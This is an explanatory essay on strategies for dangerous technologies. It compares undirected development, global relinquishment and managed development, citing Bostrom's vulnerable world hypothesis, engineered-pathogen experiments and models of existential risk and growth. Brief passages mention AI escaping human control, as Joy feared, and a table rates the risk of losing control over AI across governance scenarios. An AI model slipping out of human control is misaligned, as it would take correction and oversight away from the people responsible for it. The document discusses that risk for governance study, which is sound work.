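# Business as usual, global relinquishment or careful development: three strategies for dangerous technology

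## The three strategies and where the debate began

A few technologies could end human civilisation or permanently ruin its prospects. Nuclear weapons are the most familiar, and writers on the subject usually add engineered viruses, molecular-scale machines that copy themselves, and artificial intelligence that surpasses human abilities. Humanity could let such technologies develop without direction (business as usual). It could agree worldwide to give up the most dangerous ones (global relinquishment). Or it could keep developing them but deliberately control which come first, how fast, and under what conditions (careful development, also known as managed development).

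The choice is hard partly because technology has a good record. Beckstead and Ord (2014) point out in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* that over the past 150 years, average income in the United Kingdom rose more than sevenfold and life expectancy doubled from about 40 years to 80. Those gains are net of all the accidents and side effects. But they worry that the record may not yet include the largest risks. Societies normally learn to manage a hazard by trial and error, which is impossible if a catastrophe leaves no one to try again.

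### Four terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future, for instance through a collapse from which the survivors never recover. The usual example is a large nuclear war. President Kennedy later said that during the Cuban missile crisis the chance of war with the Soviet Union had seemed to him "somewhere between one out of three and even". Nobody knows whether such a war would have killed everyone or wrecked civilisation for good.

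Asteroids and supervolcanoes are existential risks too, but Beckstead and Ord argue that these risks are small. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping us out in each century, our chance of surviving this long would be (1 − 1/500)^2000, which is under 2 per cent. The true risk per century is therefore probably lower, provided natural hazards have not changed much. We have no comparable record for nuclear weapons, which are about eighty years old, or for technologies that nobody has built yet.

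Most of the technologies in question are dual-use, meaning they have both beneficial and destructive uses. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of research on existential risk, gives the example of CRISPR, a gene-editing method. CRISPR might one day slow or even reverse ageing, but it might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous than any in nature. A law could ban only the harmful use, but a ban on the technique would also prevent its medical use.

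Coordination means that several actors, here mostly states, each accept a limit on the understanding that the others accept it too. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a working example. According to *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007), the United Nations created it in 1957, mainly to ensure the safety of nuclear power. Since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, the agency has increasingly had the job of investigating states that may be using power generation as cover for a weapons programme.

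A state defects when it breaches such a restraint, openly or secretly, or refuses to join while others hold back. In one notorious case, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans germ weapons, and then, as Hughes recounts, secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme.

### Who decides?

What separates the three strategies is who decides whether, and when, anyone builds a dangerous technology.

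Under business as usual, whoever stands to gain from a technology decides whether to develop it, such as a firm that sees a market or an army worried about a rival army. One laboratory's refusal changes little, since another laboratory able to do the work can go ahead. The date a technology arrives is a by-product of many separate decisions. Countries still license drugs, restrict exports and inspect factories, but nobody controls the direction of development or the order in which technologies arrive worldwide.

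Relinquishment means deciding in advance that no one will develop a technology, instead of leaving the choice to each developer. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, used the word for limiting the most dangerous technologies by not pursuing some kinds of knowledge. The Biological Weapons Convention, which Joy cites as a precedent, bans weapons but not microbiology. A ban on knowledge would be much broader, since it would also restrict university and company research that nobody thinks of as military. Either kind of ban is global only if every state capable of the banned work joins.

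Careful development also takes the decision away from the developer, but does not settle it in advance. An authority or a set of agreements among states determines which work may go ahead, where, and after which safeguards. One form is differential technological development, the policy of delaying technologies that raise risk and speeding up those that protect against it. Hughes's version relies more on institutions. It would give international agencies the power to inspect laboratories, backed by penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force.

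Relinquishment differs from stagnation, in which technological progress in general slows or stops. A society might choose to stagnate, or drift into it because money or ideas ran short. A world that bans the engineering of deadlier viruses while investing heavily in fusion power and cancer drugs has relinquished a technology without stagnating. Stagnation can also occur without any bans, if laboratories of every kind stop producing anything new. Business as usual describes who makes the decisions, not how fast results come, so an undirected world could advance quickly for a century and then stall.

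Stagnation is not automatically safe either. If it lasted forever, it could count as an existential catastrophe under the definition above. Beard and Torres mention a civilisation that keeps developing but levels off well short of what it might have become.

### Engineered pathogens under each strategy

In 2001 Australian researchers altered mousepox, a virus that does not normally kill mice, and accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60 per cent, even among mice immune to the original virus. Hughes notes that they were trying to make a viral contraceptive. By 2003 a team under Mark Buller had raised the rate to 100 per cent, though it also found treatments that could protect the mice. Other groups have modified H5N1 bird flu so that it spreads through the air between ferrets. Beckstead and Ord describe these experiments and report a dispute about the flu work. Supporters say it helps vaccine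 development and disease surveillance. Opponents reply that it does little for vaccines, and that laboratories sequence natural flu samples too long after collecting them for the surveillance to be much use.

Under business as usual, any laboratory that wants to run experiments like these and can find the funds does so, and publishes the results in journals. Hughes lists influenza, plague, anthrax and SARS among the pathogens whose genomes were already public when he wrote. Vaccines are developed when somebody expects to profit from them, which is seldom the case for a disease that does not yet exist.

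Stagnation would stop progress across the whole field. Nobody would learn how to make a worse virus, but vaccines and disease monitoring wouldn't improve either, and the genomes already published would remain public.

Relinquishment would ban only the dangerous work. States might agree, for example, to forbid making pathogens deadlier or more contagious while research on cancer, crops and ordinary infections continues. The difficulty is deciding what the ban should cover. Hughes objects that forbidding all work with smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would also hold back vaccines, antibiotics and detectors for those diseases.

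Under careful development, some of the work would proceed, subject to conditions. Hughes describes a proposal by the Harvard biologist George Church for the machines that print DNA to order. Each would carry an electronic locator and software that blocks the production of dangerous pathogens. Manufacturers would sell the machines only to approved laboratories and register them with an international authority. One could also require that better vaccines and early-warning systems come first, and that experiments that make viruses more contagious come later or never. Careful development overlaps with relinquishment when it rules out work permanently, as any serious regulator presumably would for some projects.

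### From von Neumann to Oxford

In June 1955 the American magazine *Fortune* published *Can we survive technology?* by John von Neumann, a mathematician who had contributed to the work at Los Alamos and was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Von Neumann (1955) traced the danger to a mismatch of scale. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, faster machines and communications had mostly enlarged the area over which industry and armies operated, and there had always been room to expand. By 1955 technology's effects were becoming as large as the earth, while political units remained too small to contain them.

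Von Neumann argued that banning particular technologies would not help, because technologies and the sciences behind them are so intertwined that in the long run only an end to all technological progress would hold any of them back. If he was right, relinquishment cannot last without turning into stagnation. The germ-weapons treaty of 1972 is weak evidence against him. Biology advanced enormously after it, but the treaty did not restrict the underlying science, and the Soviet programme grew in spite of it.

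Von Neumann does not fit neatly under careful development either. A reader who posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, as *Can we survive technology by John von Neumann*, took him to think that differential technological development was doomed too. He recommended a long sequence of small, correct decisions, made day to day or year to year. In the closing lines, which the Institute for Advanced Study reprints in *Of Historical Note*, he says it is unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance and names only the human qualities required: "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

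Joy's essay came out in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted limits on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, chiefly because their products might copy themselves and escape control. Opponents answered within weeks. The futurist philosopher Max More (2000), in *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, argued that giving up these technologies would not promote survival and was unethical. In October the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, said the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. James Hughes, writing in 2007, accepted that the dangers were real but thought a worldwide ban would never happen, and proposed binding global regulation instead.

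Joy's critics did not simply defend business as usual. Hughes records that in 2005 Kurzweil joined Joy in condemning the online publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Of these writers, Hughes comes closest to comparing all three strategies, since he defends his regulatory regime against both bans and what he calls the "techno-libertarian" trust in an unfettered market. Joy had seen only two options, undirected growth or relinquishment, because he had dismissed escape into space and the building of defensive shields.

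Beard and Torres date existential risk studies as a unified field from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Earlier authors had mostly examined one catastrophe at a time and worried about extinction or collapse. Bostrom treated all such risks together and included the loss of humanity's potential among them. This affects the choice of strategy because the future he hoped for, with vast numbers of people living far better lives than ours, may depend on the same technologies that threaten us. Giving them up for good would then be an enormous loss. Beard and Torres stress that this reasoning rests on particular values, which even some utilitarians reject. Anyone who rejects them will think relinquishment sacrifices less. The subject had reached government by 2014, when the chapter by Beckstead and Ord appeared in the annual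 report of the British government's chief scientific adviser.

### Other ways to divide the options

The division into three strategies is a simplification. The world follows several at once. It has banned biological weapons and has inspectors monitor civil nuclear power, but has left most computing research unrestricted. Temporary bans are also hard to classify. The campaign group ETC, whose position Hughes discusses, called for a halt to all nanotechnology research until scientists had investigated the safety issues, which is relinquishment at first and perhaps careful development afterwards. A technology can also go unused without any restraint. Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, observe that not pursuing geoengineering (deliberate alteration of the planet's climate) is feasible and perhaps the default. Other risky technologies,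 by contrast, offer short-term benefits that encourage people to develop them.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) divides the options for AI differently, into four scenarios. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction as a likely result of the present course. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries jointly build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In the "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development everywhere. "Light-Touch" resembles the world of early 2025, with private companies in the lead and little regulation. In "Threat of Sabotage", progress is slow because rival states threaten to wreck each other's projects.

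The table gives their ratings of the danger in each scenario. "Bad lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Who controls development | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | States jointly | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government | High | Low | High | High |
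| Light-Touch | Mostly private companies | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rival states, by threats | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These are the judgments of two researchers who openly favour the Halt, and someone less worried about losing control of AI would fill in the third column differently. The categories are still useful. Light-Touch is close to business as usual. The Halt starts as relinquishment, but Barnett and Scher want it to last only until there is justified confidence that work can safely resume, which they think could take decades. After that, they expect cautious, coordinated development.

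The remaining two scenarios do not fit clearly into any of the three strategies. A national project puts AI under the deliberate control of one government, but that government is trying to win. Mutual sabotage slows everyone down without any agreement, and Barnett and Scher doubt that it would stay stable if states could no longer see each other's projects. So restraint can come from one state's dominance or from mutual fear, as well as from a treaty.

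## Business as usual: how undirected development builds up risk

Under business as usual, a developer need not be reckless to put everyone else in danger.

### Why nobody weighs the danger

Suppose a firm worth $1 billion expects to earn $50 million from a new technique for altering viruses, and the technique has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys a tenth of the value of civilisation. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief by Beckstead, Bostrom, Ord and four colleagues, puts the present value of all future economic activity at more than $2,000 trillion. The world's expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) is then $200 million, or four times the firm's profit. But the firm can lose at most its $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $1,000 and it goes ahead.

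Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Developers who impose such costs can gain prestige as well as money. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes a scientific culture that rewards people for making discoveries and publishing them as fast as possible. Developers can also excuse themselves by saying that somebody else will do the work if they hold back. Bostrom answers that a scientist whose efforts did not make a discovery happen sooner would be wasting time and money, and that even a month's delay could matter if the world is waiting for a defence.

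A government answers for more people than a firm does, but it can still gain by allowing the work. In the example, a country with 3 per cent of world output bears roughly 3 per cent of the expected loss, or $6 million, which is less than it gains. A country with a quarter of world output would only break even.

Countries have the same reason to spend too little on protection. Safety from global catastrophe is a global public good, so it benefits even those who paid nothing for it. Suppose that a dollar spent on tracking new diseases prevents three dollars of expected loss worldwide. A country with a fifth of world output gets 60 cents of that benefit, so spending the dollar leaves it 40 cents worse off, and smaller countries have even less reason to pay. This is why Beckstead and Ord say that markets undersupply such goods, and that even a large country acting in its citizens' interests may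 spend too little on them. For some threats the problem is worse, because a single country that refuses to cooperate could endanger all the others.

The Future of Humanity Institute estimated the value of the missing protection. It assumed a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over a century, and a loss of a tenth of civilisation's value, and concluded that insurance against the catastrophe would be worth at least $200 billion a year. The 10 per cent comes from participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks, who were presumably more worried than most people. If they overestimated the danger a hundredfold, the insurance would still be worth $2 billion a year.

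Disagreement about the size of the danger also makes it harder to protect against a global catastrophe. Protection requires cooperation, so the parties first have to agree on how much the danger matters, and they have no earlier disaster of this kind to guide them. In an ordinary market, by contrast, a few speculators who take an odd possibility seriously can move the price even if everyone else ignores it.

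Incentives within each country also work against regulation. The burden falls on the regulators and a few industries, which notice it and lobby against it. The benefits are spread thinly across everyone, and people don't see the harm that successful precautions prevent. Beckstead and Ord call this "a classic recipe for regulatory failure".

Most of the people who would lose by human extinction cannot lobby or vote, because they do not exist yet. The astronomer Carl Sagan, quoted in the institute's brief, estimated that some 500 trillion people were still to come if the population stayed level and humanity lasted ten million years. A politician who faces an election in three years gains little by protecting them.

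Conscientious developers would help, but their care offers less protection when there are many of them. Suppose that 20 well-meaning laboratories could each publish a dangerous method, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. Under business as usual, the most optimistic laboratory's judgement determines whether the method is published. If the laboratories judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Bostrom and two colleagues have named this effect the unilateralist's curse.

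### The urn of inventions

None of this shows that a technology able to ruin civilisation is out there to be found, but Bostrom's paper considers that possibility. He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. If we ever do, we will not be able to un-invent it.

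Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history in which atomic bombs are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could have begged his colleagues not to publish, but convincing them would have meant explaining why, which would have spread the secret. The American government could have shut every university physics department, but the physicists would have tried to guess the reason. Once the method was out, a ban on glass would not have removed the broken glass already scattered across the landscape. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities, live without electricity, and put up with frequent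 police raids. In the pessimistic one, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. This is less severe than existential catastrophe, but 15 per cent is still more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined.

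The default condition is roughly the present world order, and Bostrom defines it by three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch people closely enough to stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. Every state forbids murder, and murders still happen.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems among states, particularly when national security is at stake.
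- **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Business as usual changes none of this. The outcome depends on the kind of black ball, and Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes too easy. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, a world of eight billion contains 8,000 of them, and a weapon that let each of them destroy a city would create this vulnerability. A weapon that does more damage per attack can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. Most cities would probably survive if the project produced one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, but he expects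 civilisation to fall within a few years if it produced a germ that kills billions after a single release. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

A Type-2a vulnerability requires only a few powerful actors, usually states, with a strong incentive to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a Cold War in which striking first was less dangerous. In the real one, the superpowers had some 70,000 warheads at the peak in 1986, but strategists thought it practically impossible to sink all of an enemy's missile submarines at once, so a surprise attack invited retaliation. Had submarines been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have expected to escape almost unharmed, and each government would have been afraid to wait.

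In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each do slight damage because they benefit from it. Climate change would qualify if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that we faced 15°C or 20°C of warming instead of 3°C. The benefit could be small. Bostrom guesses, from how little most people give to global charity, that half the world might take a ruinous action if it saved each of them less than 1 per cent of a year's income.

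Type-0 covers accidents. American scientists predicted that Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test, would yield 6 megatons because they assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that it would not.

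These vulnerabilities count against business as usual to different degrees. Types 2a and 2b are the virus firm's problem on a larger scale, since those who act gain and others bear much of the damage. Type-1 arises when destructive power spreads to people whom no ordinary incentive would restrain. Bostrom's Type-0 could occur even in a well-coordinated world, because the decision-makers would believe that the benefits outweighed the risks. He gives a variant in which the bomb's designers know of a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and need ten more years to settle the question. They would want humanity to wait but fear that Hitler might not. If they went ahead for that reason and everyone died, rivalry would be partly to blame, and Bostrom counts the case as Type-2a.

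He does not claim that the hypothesis is true. He regards it as an open question, and says only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. (If it is true, the general remedy he sees is extremely effective policing combined with strong global governance.)

### How small risks add up

Business as usual could also end badly without a black ball, if many inventions each carried a modest risk. Suppose that 100 powerful inventions each carry an independent 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all of them safely is 0.995^100, or about 61 per cent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39 per cent. After 300 such inventions it would be about 78 per cent. Each developer decides only whether to accept a risk of 1 in 200, which some would, and nobody decides whether to accept the combined risk.

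The 0.5 per cent is made up, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.05 per cent per invention, the total would be about 5 per cent.

The other doubtful assumption is that the risks are independent, since we may be unsure how dangerous powerful inventions are in general. If there is an even chance that each carries a 1 per cent risk and an even chance that none carries any, the average is still 0.5 per cent, but the total drops to about 32 per cent, because all the danger lies in one of the two cases. Protective inventions also lower the total. If a much better way of making vaccines arrived halfway through and halved the risk from the remaining 50 inventions, the total would be about 31 per cent.

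Other connections raise the figure. A public virus genome is more dangerous once DNA-printing machines are cheap. Bostrom suggests picturing elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling one out drags others along. The calculation also counts each danger only once, when the invention arrives, whereas nuclear arsenals remain dangerous every year they exist.

### The case for leaving technology alone

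Defenders of business as usual can point out that the sevenfold rise in British incomes and the doubling of life expectancy that Beckstead and Ord describe took place while nobody was steering technology worldwide. The absence of catastrophe so far also suggests an upper bound on the risk per invention. Suppose, conservatively, that humanity has made a million inventions without a technological catastrophe on Bostrom's scale. If each had independently carried a risk of more than 3 in a million, the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe would have been below 5 per cent. A risk of 3 in a million is less than a thousandth of the 0.5 per cent in the example above.

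However, the bound applies to the average invention, which is something mundane like a better door hinge, so it is weak evidence about the risk from engineered viruses. Anyone alive to read the record will also find no human extinction in it, however high the risk was.

There is some relevant experience with nuclear weapons, but scholars disagree about what it means. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also cites Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, two prominent scholars of international security, who hold that such a war was always very unlikely. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to Bostrom's talk of luck because luck is notoriously hard to prove. That is fair, but anyone who relies on the record of avoiding nuclear war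 has to show that it was not luck, which is no easier.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls the optimists' belief the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds, roughly, that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its own destruction nearly inevitable, even if the default condition persists. Nielsen, a scientist, held this view for most of his life and supported the accompanying policy of pursuing science aggressively and restricting only the obviously harmful applications. For example, societies ban asbestos and leaded petrol but not the basic research behind them. He now doubts that this policy can work for ever.

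Regulation after the fact has sometimes succeeded. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, a success Bostrom himself contrasts with the poor record on climate change. Waiting also has the advantage that regulators know what harm they are dealing with.

The standard objection to regulating after the fact is that nobody can learn from extinction by trial and error. This holds for a disaster that comes without warning, but some disasters would give warning. A small outbreak from a laboratory, for instance, might lead to strict rules before a large one. Bostrom argues that even then there may be too little time to act. States need years to negotiate an agreement, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to sign, another may have changed its mind. Decades of open fear during the Cold War produced only limited disarmament. But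 a blogger might suddenly explain how anyone could turn a new journal article into a weapon, leaving days or hours to respond. Regulation after the fact suits harms that build up slowly and visibly, as ozone loss did.

A less intrusive fix is to charge developers for the danger they create. Economists have long recommended taxes on harmful side effects, and Nielsen has tentatively proposed a danger tax on AI companies. The Future of Humanity Institute suggests requiring institutes that do potentially dangerous research to insure against catastrophic accidents. A charge of $200 million would stop the virus firm. But somebody would have to produce the one-in-a-million estimate, the firm might move to a country that charges nothing, and no insurer could pay out after the worst accidents.

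Controlling technologies in advance also assumes that someone can tell the dangerous ones from the safe ones before they exist, and experts have been poor at this. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that the physicist Lord Rutherford had dismissed useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, whose inhabitants would have no reason to fear fire until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. After that, any of them with a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the landscape alight.

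If regulators did no better than chance, they would hold up remedies as often as threats. Research on cheaper vaccines might also help someone produce pathogens. Undirected progress at least brings remedies along with dangers, and faster progress in every field should bring the remedies sooner. In some growth models, richer societies also buy more safety. Bostrom accepts that affordable protection would close a vulnerability, but he suspects that it will never exist for some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones. Discovering a remedy also doesn't make people safe immediately, because a vaccine has to reach billions of people and an attacker needs to release a pathogen only once.

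Bostrom thinks regulators can do better than chance, at least sometimes. He modifies the urn so that the balls have different textures, which give some clue to their colour. Laser enrichment of uranium, for example, could make bomb material easier to produce while lowering the price of nuclear energy only slightly. Ćirković wants to go further and have researchers map the possible technologies in advance, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and mark the dangerous branches. He argues that a good mechanic can find the fault in a car with tens of thousands of parts by knowing how the parts work together, but that car has already been built, unlike the technologies on the map. To show that critics should not call the map impossible, Ćirković lists confident forecasts that failed, such as Orville Wright's claim that no flying machine would ever get from New York to Paris. These failures also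 suggest that experts would have trouble drawing the map.

Whoever controls the development of technology could also abuse that power. Governments killed tens of millions of their own citizens in the twentieth century. An authority able to stop any laboratory in the world could protect favoured companies, crush its opponents, or keep the most dangerous technologies for itself. Governments may also fail to use their power to correct externalities. Many states, for example, subsidise fossil fuels that they could tax.

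Bostrom concedes that pervasive surveillance could shield despots from rebellion, and that a world government committed to a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. Ćirković adds that totalitarian rule may itself add people to the "apocalyptic residual", those who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. His main example is a scientist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards beat her father to death.

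The fear that governments might abuse controls on technology is a strong argument against constant surveillance of everyone, but a much weaker one against licensing machines that print DNA. It also counts to some extent against business as usual, which leaves those same governments free to build weapons. Bostrom estimates that the nuclear powers have spent well over $10 trillion on their arsenals.

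Leaving technology alone now may not keep governments restrained later. Bostrom expects that if easily made nuclear weapons had ruined a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He suggests that a surveillance system with safeguards, started in calmer times, might lower the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse system that a government would set up in a panic.

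## Stagnation: whether stopping progress makes the world safer

A world that stopped technological progress would draw no more dangerous inventions from Bostrom's urn. But it would still have its existing weapons, and it would have only today's defences against them for as long as the stagnation lasted.

### Waiting and moving

Bostrom named these two kinds of danger in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on advanced AI. State risk accumulates as long as the world stays in a certain condition. For example, while missiles stand ready to launch, a nuclear war is more likely within a century than within a decade. Step risk comes once, during a transition, and does not depend on how long anyone waited beforehand. If a nuclear explosion could have ignited the atmosphere, as Teller suggested in 1942, the first test would have been as deadly in 2045 as in 1945.

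Stagnation avoids the risks of future steps but prolongs exposure to existing ones. Suppose that existing weapons carry a 0.1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe each year, and that one further step, with a risk of 10 per cent, would remove the danger for good. If the world stands still instead, its cumulative risk exceeds that of the step after about 105 years and reaches about 63 per cent after 1,000 years (1 − 0.999^1,000). Waiting a century and then taking the step brings the total risk to about 19 per cent.

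If the yearly risk is much lower, standing still for 1,000 years is safer than taking the step. At 1 in 100,000 a year, the total risk over that time is about 1 per cent, and it would take more than 10,000 years to equal the risk of the step. For a wait of 1,000 years, the two risks are equal when the yearly risk is about 1 in 9,500.

The example also assumes that the step leads to a safe state, and many steps don't. Building the first atomic bomb was a step that created a state risk, which has lasted ever since. A new technology that carried a 10 per cent risk and left the missiles in place would increase the total risk over any length of time.

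### How dangerous is it to stand still?

For most of history, stagnation was not very dangerous. Beckstead and Ord calculated that the survival of our own species suggests a natural extinction risk below about 1 in 500 per century. Their same calculation for *Homo erectus*, which lasted about 18,000 centuries, suggests a ceiling nearer 1 in 5,000. They give the chance of surviving that long at that risk as under 2 per cent, but (1 − 1/5,000)^18,000 is about 2.7 per cent. The error hardly matters, because a risk of about 1 in 4,600 would bring the chance down to 2 per cent.

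Later estimates are similar or lower. Expert consensus now dates our species to about 300,000 years ago, according to the online *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, a 2022 book by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill. With that date, the ceiling on risk implied by our own survival drops from about 1 in 500 to about 1 in 770. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic analysis of whether progress endangers civilisation, cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues of less than 1 in 870,000 a year.

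If the natural risk is 1 in 500 a century, waiting 1,000 years carries a risk of about 2 per cent. If it is 1 in 870,000 a year, the figure is about 0.1 per cent. A civilisation that had stopped progressing before it invented any weapon of mass destruction could therefore have waited a long time, but not for ever. MacAskill conservatively estimates that the earth will remain habitable for humans for another 500 million years, but a species that faced a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 and never reduced it would last only 870,000 years on average.

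If progress stopped now, nuclear weapons and published virus genomes would still exist, and the fossil record contains no information about the risk they pose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner put today's risk from human activity at about 0.1 per cent a year, a much-cited assumption from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. That is 870 times the upper limit they cite for natural risk, but anyone who thinks that some people would survive and rebuild after almost any nuclear war could defend a far lower number.

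The yearly risk might also change after progress stopped. It could rise, because methods now known in only a few laboratories could spread to thousands of people without any new discovery. It could also fall, because safety depends on politics as well as technology. Governments have dismantled most of the nuclear warheads that existed at the 1986 peak, mainly by agreement. If better politics halved a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent every 50 years, the total risk over all future time would be about 7 per cent, less than the 10 per cent step. But the improvement would have to continue indefinitely, and a century of hostile governments could undo it.

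Safety research could also lower the risk. A general stagnation would stop that research, but a pause on one technology would not. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models AI development with both kinds of risk. During a pause, the step risk disappears. The state risk continues, but it shrinks as researchers learn how to make existing systems safer. In the baseline case, a year of such research cuts the risk at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes a similar calculation, but warns that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

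### Faster through the dangerous stretch

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how total risk changes if technology as a whole advances faster or slower. They begin with the hazard rate, the chance of existential catastrophe per year at a given moment. Adding up the hazard rate over all future years gives the cumulative risk, X, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). In the earlier example, 1,000 years at 0.1 per cent a year make X equal to 1, so the chance of survival is e^(−1), the same 37 per cent. Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if X is finite, so the hazard rate must eventually fall towards zero fast enough to keep X finite.

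In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is, so faster progress means less time at each level of risk. Suppose civilisation has to pass through three levels, with yearly risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05 per cent, before it reaches safety. If it spends a century at each, the cumulative hazard is 0.45 and the chance of catastrophe is about 36 per cent. If it spends 50 years at each, the cumulative hazard halves and the chance drops to about 20 per cent. People living through the faster version might still think it reckless, since they would reach the most dangerous level 50 years earlier.

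A civilisation that stopped at the first of these levels would never face the 0.3 per cent risk. After 450 years, however, it would have run as much risk as by going through all three levels at the slower pace, and its total risk would keep growing. In the model, permanent stagnation therefore makes catastrophe certain, however low the hazard rate, as long as the rate stays above some fixed positive number. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if such shocks kept happening, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

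If advanced technology never becomes safe, catastrophe will come eventually at any speed of progress. Faster progress then cannot make catastrophe more likely in the very long run, but it can make it come sooner. For example, civilisation could expect to last 10,000 years if stagnation held the yearly risk at 0.01 per cent, but only 200 years if growth quickly led to a permanent yearly risk of 0.5 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in this way. Someone who cares mainly about the next few thousand years could reasonably choose stagnation even if it eventually ends in catastrophe.

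### Why a richer world might buy more safety

So far nothing in the model explains why the risk should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation is that people who are already rich will give up more consumption for safety. They write the hazard rate as

δ = k × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume, and k is a constant. The policy variable x is the share of that maximum that they consume. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for things like disease surveillance or by banning profitable but risky methods of production. The exponent α is positive, so better technology always raises the risk if policy stays the same. The exponent β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers the risk.

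The result depends on β being larger than α. With α at 1 and β at 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard rate, but halving x cuts it to a quarter. If technology doubles and people put the entire gain into safety, their consumption stays the same and the risk falls by half. If β were no larger than α, putting the entire gain into safety would not reduce the risk, and only giving up consumption altogether could prevent a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also set β above 1, so that each further sacrifice reduces the risk by less than the one before.

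An imaginary planner then chooses x at every moment to maximize well-being, giving future well-being less weight than present well-being. The planner weighs the loss from consuming slightly less against the gain from a slightly better chance of survival. Early on, consumption is low and extra consumption matters a lot, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the risk rises as technology advances. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Eventually the planner begins to cut x, and the hazard rate starts to fall. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have also found it in models of pollution.

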